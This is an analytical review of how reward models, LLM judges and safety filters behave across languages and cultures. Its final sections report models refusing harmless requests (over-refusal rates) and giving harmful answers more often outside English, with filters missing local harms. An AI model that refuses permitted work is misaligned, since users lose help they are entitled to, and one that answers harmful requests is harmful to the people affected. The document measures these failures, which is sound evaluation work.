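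This measure is a sum over tokens, so it rises when tokenizers cut less familiar languages into more pieces. With URM's underlying model, the total was 9,441 for the average Hebrew answer, 2.6 times the 3,603 for the average English one, but the average per token was about 34 in both. Almost the whole difference therefore comes from the number of tokens, and the correlation might only mean that reward models give higher scores to answers with more tokens. The team argues that the total is the right measure, because the content is the same and averaging hides the model's difficulty. That may be right, but the figures look odd. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama's, would give an average of about 12 per token. A trained model's average should be far lower, so a value of 34 suggests an error somewhere in the calculation.

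Three other measures don't depend on token probabilities, and they are more convincing. URM scores several qualities of an answer separately, and these component scores disagreed more in the languages where it gave higher scores. Its uncertainty estimate was also higher in those languages, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.43. For two of the judges, the team sampled five written judgements of each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. This difference correlated with the average score at 0.68 for one judge and 0.65 for the other.

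Reward models thus tend to give higher scores in the languages where they are more uncertain. If uncertainty caused the higher scores, a model should also give higher scores to more surprising answers within a single language, but the direction varies by model and category. In Chat-Hard, BTRM, another of the reward models, gave more surprising answers significantly higher scores in all 23 languages, while URM gave them significantly lower scores in all 23. In Safety, URM gave them higher scores in every language. In nearly every combination of model and category, language still helped predict the score after the team controlled for surprise. Uncertainty may be part of the cause, but nobody has yet explained why the shift usually favours languages with less text.

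### Could translation errors explain the gaps?

All these comparisons depend on the quality of the translations. If Google Translate garbles the better answer in a pair, a reward model that scores the other one higher isn't making a mistake.

Papers disagree about how M-RewardBench was translated. Zhou and colleagues write that professional human translators produced every language version. Gureja and colleagues, who built the benchmark, say they used Google Translate and then had people check and filter the results. They list the lack of a comparison with human translations as a limitation. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a set of multilingual judges, gives the same account of the process as Gureja and colleagues. The builders' account is surely correct, so the content that Zhou and colleagues call identical may differ in places.

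Gureja and colleagues checked how much translation quality matters by also translating the test with NLLB, a weaker open model from Meta. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations. That is similar to the judges' average drop of 3%, so better translations might close much of their remaining gap. But the experiment only compares two machine translations, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would rise with perfect ones.

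*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading translation errors can be in a maths test. The test, MGSM, has 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French, a strange gap for a language with so much text. Part of the gap arose because the program that read the answers couldn't handle French number formatting. Fixing this raised the French score to 90.0%.

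Many of the translations were also wrong. In the German version, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost five times less, and a question about how many girls were not in the scouts lost its "not". After Peter and colleagues corrected the problems, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, which reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

The team's method makes the result look slightly better than it is. Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, the team had Google's Gemini retranslate it, repeating or rewording the translation until the models could solve it. This leaves few questions in the test that strong models fail. However, the errors the team found were real, and so was the problem with the number formats.

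Correcting number formats and translation errors removed nearly all of GPT-5's gap between English and French. For GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, the same corrections only narrowed the gap between English and Swahili from 22.0 points to 18.4. After them, the model scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

MM-Eval's maths questions come from MGSM, so they probably contain some of these errors. If the German question says that the orange costs five times less, a solution that follows the German text will reach a different answer from the official one. MM-Eval would then mark a reward model wrong for scoring that solution above one that fits the English question.

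Translation errors can explain only so much of the drop in M-RewardBench scores, because every model read the same translations. URM lost 20.8 points in Chat, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6. If bad translations had made the better answers worse, GPT-4 Turbo should have had trouble with them too. Qwen3.6 now agrees with the labels on 90.8% of all items, so it is unlikely that much more than a tenth of them are unusable. Clumsy wording may still confuse a weak model more than a strong one, but that model would also have trouble with the clumsy Hindi that chatbots sometimes write, so its low score would reflect a real weakness.

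The score shifts are harder to judge. Translation errors generally make an answer worse, which should lower its score, but Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in lower-resource languages. Errors might still have helped some of the answers in their main comparison, since these were the worse ones to begin with, and a translation that makes an offensive or illogical sentence less clear could make it look better.

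Machine translation could also raise scores even when it introduces no errors. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, favours machine-translated text over human-written text, most strongly in low-resource languages. In M-RewardBench, the English answers are originals and all the others are machine translations. If reward models have the same bias, the Hindi and Greek answers score higher partly because Google Translate produced them, and the scores of answers that a chatbot writes directly in those languages would be raised less. This would fit the small differences that Zhang and colleagues found using answers a chatbot had written itself, although their choice of languages could explain those differences equally well.

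Researchers could separate the two explanations by machine-translating the English answers into another language and back. If the English scores rose, translation would be at least partly responsible. They could also reverse the direction of translation by having native speakers write good and bad answers in Hindi and professional translators put them into English. If the Hindi originals still scored higher than their English translations, translation could not be the reason.

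## When raters share the language but not the culture

Even with flawless translation, raters can misjudge answers because they don't know the user's customs. Suppose a man in Delhi asks a chatbot, in English, how much money to give at a colleague's wedding. One answer suggests 1,101 rupees in an envelope, because many Indians add one rupee to a round sum for luck. The other suggests looking at the couple's gift registry or sending a cheque for about $100. A rater in Ohio understands both answers perfectly. But every wedding she has been to had a registry, and the extra rupee looks like a typing mistake to her, so she picks the second answer.

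Her choice goes into the preference data, usually with no record of where either person lives. A reward model trained on many such choices will tend to score advice to use the registry above advice to give the envelope, for anyone who asks in English. Because this gap is regional, the coverage ratio for English would not show it.

A short note on Indian customs would be enough to correct this rater. It would help less if the man had asked whether his widowed mother should move in with him or into a care home. People in Delhi disagree about that too, so no note could settle which answer is right.

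### Can reward models tell cultures apart?

Reward models and LLM judges are fairly good at picking the locally appropriate answer, but they struggle with questions about values. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test of 8,576 prompts across ten cultures, each tied to one language. Each prompt has four answers, one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover everyday customs, values, safety, and language (mainly idioms).

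Models wrote all the answers. The team gave a strong model a reference text about the culture in question to produce the right answer, and gave models a text about a different culture to produce the wrong ones. In the Delhi example, the registry answer might come from a model given a text about American weddings. Three annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture, with agreement above 80%. A right answer in CARB is therefore one that fits a reference text, and people in that culture might choose a different answer.

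| Evaluator | Type | German | Vietnamese | Arabic | English | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Judge | 83.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 85.3% | 73.5% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 84.5% | 74.3% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 78.1% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 75.3% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 77.5% | 71.0% |

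English was the worst or second-worst language for each of the top four judges. Each culture has its own questions, so this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 handles German culture better than the cultures of English-speaking countries. The judges did unexpectedly badly on English idioms, where the right and wrong answers differed only subtly.

Comparing evaluators on the same questions is safer. The two reward models in the table scored higher than the judges in English and lower in the other three languages, as you would expect if the reward models were trained mostly on English judgements. But CARB gives only one score for English and one for Arabic, so it can't show whether a reward model confuses the cultures of Ohio and Delhi, or of Morocco and Iraq.

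Reward models scored highest on safety and lowest on values. The safety prompts come from collections of toxic text, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model recognises harms specific to one country. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion and family. CARB bases the right answer on public opinion in each country, which is rarely unanimous. A reward model trained on real Thai raters might sometimes prefer an answer that a large minority of Thais would give, which would be scored as wrong.

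CARB scores predicted how well chatbots handled cultural questions after training. The team used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chatbot, then gave each copy three tests of cultural knowledge and fit. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results (r² above 0.6), while scores on M-RewardBench, the translated test of general ability, accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests and had also helped to write CARB's questions, which could have inflated the correlation. But the relationship also held on the third test, which has fixed answers. A developer choosing a reward model for users in several cultures would therefore learn more from CARB than from M-RewardBench.

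Some evaluators respond more to the name of a culture than to the custom being described. The team took 300 examples from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the test and edited the answers in four ways. One edit changed the custom but kept the culture's name. The others removed the name, changed the language of the answer, or rephrased it. A good evaluator should react strongly to a wrong custom and hardly at all to the other changes. The best reward model and the two best judges did so, but the other seven evaluators in the experiment did the opposite.

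One of those seven reward models might give a high score to "In India, guests usually buy from the couple's registry" because the sentence mentions India. A chatbot trained on its scores could learn to name the country without learning the custom. The paper's abstract presents this as a general fault of reward models, but the best ones in its experiment didn't have it.

Better preference data seems to help. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, an existing judge with 7 billion parameters scored 54.6%, and 75.5% after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own mix of preference data. They also developed a method that trains a judge to write down culturally grounded criteria before deciding. A model of the same size trained this way on the same data scored 78.8%, so most of the improvement came from the data. The team created some of that data itself, and if it resembles CARB's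 questions, the gain would be smaller on an independent test.

### What tuning did to earlier chatbots

Training after pretraining can widen the gap between speakers of the same language, although preference judgements may not be the main cause. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training, all far weaker than current models.

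The researchers compared dialects using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each transcript stopped just before the right guess, and the models had to supply the word. Before tuning, the models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, and accuracy differed by about one percentage point between dialects. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

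Instruction data caused most of the change. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning had much smaller effects, although in one model it added a significant gain for American English. A gap may also have existed before tuning without showing in the scores, since a model that fails more than 90% of the time has little room to do better in one dialect than another.

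Tuning also shifted the models' answers to opinion questions. Ryan and colleagues compared answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' answers 2.5 points more than with Americans'. Afterwards they agreed with Americans' answers 3.5 points more. Every model tested switched from agreeing more with Nigerians' answers to agreeing more with Americans'. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to agreement with people in Jordan and China, but not relative to agreement with people in Germany, Australia or Brazil.

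American raters can't be blamed for all of this, because GPT-4 made the preference judgements for three of the four chatbots in the study. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human judgements, but Meta had not released the version from before preference tuning, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the stage before it.

A reward model's biases don't always reach the chatbot, either. Ryan and colleagues gave one reward model, Starling, 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above all but one of the other countries. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll closely matched that of American adults, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet the chatbot trained with Starling ranked countries much as its base model did. The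 researchers conclude that a reward model has little influence on topics that don't come up during training. If they are right, hiring Indian raters would do little for the man in Delhi unless the training prompts also included questions like his.

### Do people in different countries choose differently?

The simplest way to separate culture from language is to keep the language the same and vary where people come from. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and asked them each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

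The models' ranking depended on where the raters were born. Counting only people born in Africa moved Mistral-7B up seven places, and counting only people born in Asia moved Llama-7B down seven. But the middle of the ranking also changed a lot when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. A region needed only 20 participants to get its own ranking, so some regional differences may well be due to chance. Some regional labels are also misleading, since 94% of participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

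People's backgrounds had some effect on what they asked about. The researchers tested 638 links between personal characteristics and topics, and found 73 to be significant at a level where chance alone would produce about six. For example, participants from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. So when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, the choice of raters also affects which subjects the preference data cover.

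Meta's survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is better suited to comparing countries because it had 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and offered them all the same answers. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel ideas or advice on talking to one's mother, and chose one of four answers to each prompt. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, for example religious tradition and secular reasoning. A third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

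The researchers scored each person's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. The scores varied widely within each country, but their distribution looked similar across all five. The same two scales separate countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as God and abortion. The researchers suspect their own prompts were too ordinary to bring out such differences.

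These results support a common reply to concerns about raters' nationality, that people within a country differ more from each other than countries do. But the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. The researchers had a good reason for this, since the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression and so gave one side an extra option. Its popularity nevertheless differed greatly between countries:

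| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

If each choice of the default counts as 1, any other choice counts as 0, and the countries have equal weight, the overall average is 0.49 and the total variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The variance of the five country averages is about 0.0075, so country accounts for only about 3% (0.0075 / 0.25) of the variation in individual choices.

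The reply is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that raters' nationality is unimportant. Nationality can explain only 3% of the variance in choices even when countries differ by 26 points. Knowing that someone is Indian tells you little about what that person will choose, but a developer who has to pick one default answer for everybody needs to know that the answer won most of the choices in the United States and only about a third in India.

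Some of that difference may have nothing to do with culture. People who click at random would choose the default 25% of the time, so a less attentive sample in India would lower the figure there. The default may also have sounded less natural in translation, although half of the Indian participants saw the English version. But the survey could also understate cultural differences, because the researchers wrote the prompts in English and dropped a few that didn't suit other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Prompts written first in Hindi might have divided the countries more.

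More varied raters also need more varied answers to choose from. When models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time. That share rose to 60% when the researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values.

Training also worked better with the wider choice of answers. The researchers tried to make a small Llama model more traditional, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. When they used the original PRISM answers, GPT-4o judged the tuned model more traditional than the untuned one 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected if nothing had changed. With the more varied answers, the figure was 81%.

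Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, its public dataset of comparisons, from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that preferences learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for preferences learned from Community Alignment itself. The reward model's original scores predicted 63.6%, so adjusting them to PRISM's participants made them less accurate for Meta's raters. The two datasets also differ in topics, languages and how the answers were written, so the raters' cultures may explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

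Collecting judgements from many people in each country is still better than guessing what people of a given nationality prefer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that real judgements can reveal similarities between groups as well as differences. A developer who tells a model to answer "like an Indian" may exaggerate how much Indian raters differ from others.

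### Should raters mirror users?

Whether a rater pool should resemble a chatbot's users depends on what the developer wants the raters to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent. Each role leads to a different choice of raters for the Delhi question:

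| Role | Suitable raters | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | No need to match users |
| Evidence about facts | People who know Indian weddings | Enough knowledgeable people for each place |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A cross-section of that community | A representative sample in each community |
| Authority | A random group representing the population | Shares that match the population |

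OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is an example of using raters to extend the designers' judgement. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters for agreement with their own judgements. Coyne argues that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced in such a project, since the raters are supposed to resemble the designers. But designers who want answers to follow local standards need raters who know those standards. For example, a designer in San Francisco who wants the man in Delhi to get useful advice has to hire someone who knows Indian weddings.

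If raters provide evidence about facts or harms, matching each country's share of traffic is the wrong target. Coyne draws on the idea that people are often best placed to see how a decision could harm them, so a wide range of raters matters more than exact proportions. A country with 0.1% of the traffic may need far more than 0.1% of the judgements before anyone notices a mistake about it.

The case for having raters mirror users is strongest if raters have authority. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose claim to decide rests on random and representative selection. A coverage ratio near 1 would then be a sensible goal, if it counted people instead of messages so that heavy users didn't get extra votes. The developer would also have to accept decisions it disliked. But matching today's users would leave out people who avoid chatbots because the answers in their language are poor,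 so a sample of the whole population would be fairer. Someone would still have to decide which population settles which question, because a worldwide majority vote on wedding gifts in Delhi would make little sense.

There is some evidence that representative groups of raters make better choices for everyone. In an experiment with PRISM's British and American participants, Kirk and colleagues let groups of different sizes and backgrounds pick their favourite model, then measured how well that model suited the rest of the population. Larger and more representative groups picked models that suited others better, especially minorities. This is a reason to recruit broadly even if raters have no right to decide anything. But the experiment compared groups within each country, so it doesn't show how well a British group's choice would suit people in India.

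Coyne would also leave some decisions with the designers, because a company has a legitimate interest in its product's tone and is easier to hold responsible if it can't say that the raters decided. He therefore recommends different procedures for different questions. Designers could settle matters of style, knowledgeable raters could check facts, a sample of the community could judge what is offensive, and a representative body could decide how to handle political controversies.

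If a developer recruits a broad group of raters to learn what a community finds offensive, it can defeat that purpose by removing raters who disagree with its staff or discarding questions on which raters disagree with each other. Such filters are reasonable when the question has a factual answer, such as the correct dose of a medicine.

Meta's work on Community Alignment shows how hard it is to recruit raters who mirror chatbot users. The researchers asked a vendor for raters who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender and education, and used national figures for ethnicity. In the Indian sample, 69% of the raters were men and about 82% had a post-secondary degree. Many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by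 education. All the raters, including those who judged answers in Hindi, also had to know some English, as in NVIDIA's project.

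## Safety behaviour in underrepresented languages

The leading chatbots now decline harmful requests almost as reliably in several other languages as in English. Smaller open models still give more harmful answers outside English, and the filters developers add to chatbots often let through material that local people would object to. Researchers measure these failures in different ways, and some of the gaps they report are partly a result of their methods.

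### Four kinds of failure

A chatbot can fail a student in Jakarta who writes to it in Indonesian in several ways. It may answer a harmful question, such as how to steal patient records from a hospital, or refuse a harmless one, such as how hospitals protect those records. It may misread her Indonesian and answer a question she didn't ask. It may also help her write an essay that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim, which an Indonesian Christian would notice but a reader in Ohio could easily miss.

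| Failure | What a test needs | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Requests that a chatbot should decline | Share that get a harmful answer (the unsafe-answer rate) |
| Refusing a harmless request | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Share that the chatbot refuses (the over-refusal rate) |
| Misunderstanding the request | A separate label for irrelevant or garbled answers | Share of answers with that label |
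| Missing a local harm | Prompts that local people wrote and labelled | Share of the harmful ones that a chatbot or filter accepts |

These failures can hide one another. A model with very poor Burmese will often give a useless answer to a harmful request, which keeps its unsafe-answer rate low. That rate may rise as its Burmese improves. A model that refuses every request is useless, but its unsafe-answer rate is zero.

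*IndicSafe* (2026) separates some of these failures by using four labels. The team tested ten models with 6,000 prompts about South Asian subjects in 12 Indic languages. Of the 60,000 answers, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Grok-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time, while the Qwen and Mistral models gave unsafe answers 49.5% and 45.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet refused 27% of the prompts, but that isn't an over-refusal rate, because some prompts should be refused.

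*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that tests in which a model writes freely confuse safety failures with basic language failures. The researchers instead use a forced choice, in which they supply ready-made answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, poor grammar in a language such as Burmese can't affect the result. But a forced choice doesn't show what the model would have written to a user.

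### How grading can create or hide a gap

Few research teams can pay speakers of every language to read thousands of answers, so teams usually have a model grade the answers, either in the original language or after translation into English. Translation can make the count of unsafe answers too high or too low. If the translator drops a "not", as happened to a German question in the maths test discussed earlier, a warning turns into advice. An insult may lose its force in English and pass as harmless. A translator may also turn a garbled answer into fluent instructions, which the grader then marks as dangerous even though no reader could have followed the original.

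A short formula shows how much this can matter:

measured rate = u × s + (1 − u) × f

Here u is the true share of unsafe answers, s is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in both English and Indonesian. In English, the grader flags 95% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones, so the measured rate is 5.7%. In translated Indonesian, it flags only 80% of unsafe answers but 6% of safe ones, so the measured rate is 9.7%. The model appears much less safe in Indonesian although its true rate is the same in both languages. If translation only made the grader miss more unsafe answers, and f stayed at 1%, the measured rate would be 4.95% and the model would look slightly safer in Indonesian than in English.

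The same problem arises when a grader reads the original language but doesn't know it well. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 75 English prompts and their machine translations into five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Tagalog and Yoruba. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

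A small filter model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged 9.3% of safe answers in these languages, that would account for the whole gap. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that this filter was much worse at classifying answers in Southeast Asian languages than in English. The filter could also have missed unsafe answers, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than 9.3 points.

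The sample is also small for comparing individual languages. Each language has the same prompts, so if English and Tagalog were equally safe, the five prompts with different results would all favour the same language about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). For Swahili and Bengali, which each have eight such prompts, the figure is below 1%. The highest rate in the study, 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts, is six answers out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of translation, grading errors, thin pretraining and cultural framing.

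### Where leading models have closed the gap

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers 16 kinds of harm in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic combines the languages into one figure. It reports two versions of each result, one for the model alone and one for Anthropic's website, where the company adds its own instructions to every conversation:

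| Model | Harmful answers, model alone | Harmful answers, website | Over-refusals, model alone | Over-refusals, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The first two columns are 100% minus the harmless-response rates in the card. Much of Fable 5.1's 5.33% comes from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request but then give practical details intended to reduce harm. Anthropic grades strictly, so it counted many of these answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

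A combined figure can hide a bad result in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, 5.33% could mean that all seven had that rate, or that six had about 3% and Hindi had about 19%. The website's combined rate of 0.47% leaves much less room for this, since the Hindi rate would be only 3.3% (7 × 0.47%) even if every harmful answer had been in Hindi. The model alone refused no harmless prompts in any language, so it has no over-refusal gap between English and the other six languages, at least on Anthropic's prompts.

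*Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. But the seven leave out Spanish and Portuguese, two of the three most common languages after English on ChatGPT. They also leave out Swahili, Bengali and Burmese, where you would expect more harmful answers.

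For OpenAI's and Google's models, the independent test by Tasawong and colleagues gives a comparison with English in languages that Anthropic doesn't cover. One part of it uses 600 prompts from existing English safety tests, of which 349 are harmful. The team translated them into Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese with Google's software, and people fluent in both languages corrected the results. Each model answered every prompt three times. The table gives the share of all answers that were unsafe, including answers to harmless prompts:

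| Model | English | Seven Southeast Asian languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 5.2% | 4.8% | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4.1% | 8.2% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8.3% | 13.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 9.1% | 16.4% | 7.3 |

If all the unsafe answers were responses to harmful prompts, the unsafe-answer rates for those prompts would be about 1.7 times these figures, or 28% for Llama-3.1 in the Southeast Asian languages.

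The same filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, graded the answers in all eight languages. It is more accurate in English, so it may have missed some harmful answers in the other seven. But even if it missed half of GPT-4.1's unsafe answers, at most 3.2% of that model's answers would be unsafe. So for OpenAI's and Google's models, the gap in these seven languages was already small in 2025 on requests that are harmful everywhere. The average over the seven could still hide a weak result in one language, such as Burmese.

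The gap between languages can change quickly from one model version to the next. Google's open 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 gave twice as many unsafe answers in the Southeast Asian languages as in English, while the larger, newer Gemma-3 gave slightly fewer in those languages than in English. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1 has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3 but had the largest gap in the table.

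Tasawong and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that models are more willing to respond in Southeast Asian languages, at the expense of safety. Their response rate does not distinguish refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, and an ideal model would respond to only about 42% of these prompts. Three of the eleven models responded to fewer of these prompts in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. For three of the others, the published rates are identical to the first decimal place in every column, which suggests a copying error.

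### Harms that outsiders miss

Translated tests contain only harms that someone thought of in English. To find others, Tasawong and colleagues asked native speakers to pick topics from their own countries, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures, and write a safe and an unsafe prompt about each. This produced 1,338 topics from seven countries. For another set of prompts, the team listed things that people in each country should not do, then wrote requests to promote them, explain how to do them, or present them as good behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the answers. All these prompts also exist in English, so the researchers could tell whether a filter's errors came from the language or the culture.

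For the second set, four annotators labelled each prompt and answer as safe or harmful. They disagreed more about local matters than about general ones. For example, people in Thailand disagree about whether criticism of the royal family is safe. The law there bans insulting the family but not criticising it. The team added a third label, "sensitive", for disputed or potentially upsetting items, and it became the most common label for these prompts.

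The 50 annotators who decided what counts as locally harmful were a narrow group, all students at leading universities who had passed an English test. A farmer in the Philippines or a monk in Myanmar might judge harm differently. The paper lists three annotators for Filipino, which is inconsistent with its description of four per item.

The researchers tested 20 models as filters, along with four commercial filtering services. They measured each filter with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The measure combines the two over all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 100. These are the scores of five filters on chatbot answers:

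| Filter | General harms, English | General harms, Southeast Asian languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 91.3 | 89.8 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 92.1 | 86.8 | 67.1 | 64.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 80.1 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 61.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 82.8 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 48.6 |

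On average across all the filters, switching from English to another language lowered the score by about 6 points. Changing the subject from general harms to local taboos lowered it by about 21 points for answers and 36 for prompts, in English as well as in the other languages. Even a perfect English translation of a Burmese user's question would therefore leave most of this problem in place.

Part of the 36-point drop, however, comes from a difference in how many items count as harmful in each set. A filter that flags items at random scores roughly the percentage of harmful items in the set, which is 58 for the general prompts but only 22 for the prompts about taboos, because the team counts sensitive prompts as safe. For answers, the team counts sensitive items as harmful, which makes the two percentages similar (42% and 39%), so the 21-point drop is a fairer estimate. But about 85% of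 the "harmful" answers about taboos are labelled "sensitive", and annotators disagreed on many of those. When a filter lets such an answer through, it may be missing a harm that is obvious to locals, or its verdict may match the views of some locals but not others.

This also affects the paper's most alarming figure, that LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified more than 99% of the harmful answers to safe prompts. In nearly all of those pairs, annotators had labelled both the prompt and the answer as sensitive. The filter failed less often on clearly harmful material, but when both the prompt and the answer counted as harmful, it still passed both as safe 25% of the time.

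Filters performed much better on the prompts that native speakers had written, in which the harm was usually obvious and only the setting was local. LlamaGuard-3 8B averaged 97.3 on the English versions. But at its normal threshold, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 48.7 on the prompts about Thailand and above 70 for every other country. All these prompts were in English, so the gap is regional.

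The threshold probably explains much of the filter's failure to block harmful Thai prompts. If the filter averaged 97.3 over seven countries, it can't have scored below 81 for Thailand, so it must have ranked most of the harmful Thai prompts above the safe ones. Tasawong and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 8B generally worked best with a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. A single threshold causes the same problem for reward models, because their scores shift from one language to another. Lowering the threshold would require no extra annotation, but someone would have to check how many harmless Thai prompts the filter then blocked.

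*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that newer filters cover many more languages, 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but that much of their training data is machine-translated from English. Such data seems to help with general harms, since Qwen3Guard lost only 1.5 points on general answers outside English, less than most filters. Translated data can't teach a filter about taboos missing from English datasets, though Qwen3Guard still came first on answers about taboos.

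### Training a filter on local harms

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained filters on data about Southeast Asian subjects to fill this gap. A model first wrote guidelines for each combination of topic, country and label. A second model then wrote prompts in the role of a person of a given age and sex from that country. This detail matters because advice that suits one country can be wrong in its neighbour. At the Songkran new year festival, for example, people bathe Buddha images at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand.

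A model also labelled the items, judging each one ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). The team averaged the scores and labelled items below 0.33 "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and those in between "sensitive". If four of the ten judgements were 0.5, four were 0.75 and two were 1, the average would be 0.7 and the item would count as harmful. Repeating the judgement lets the label reflect the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how much Indonesians would disagree about the item.

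The team removed items that a simple word count could classify, which left about 870,000 per language. Finally, 32 native speakers checked 100 items each. They rated 79.5% as good and 12.3% as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.2% were poorly written and mislabelled, and most of those were in Burmese, where the model sometimes mixed in Thai and English. At that rate, each language would have about 70,000 bad items on average, and Burmese far more.

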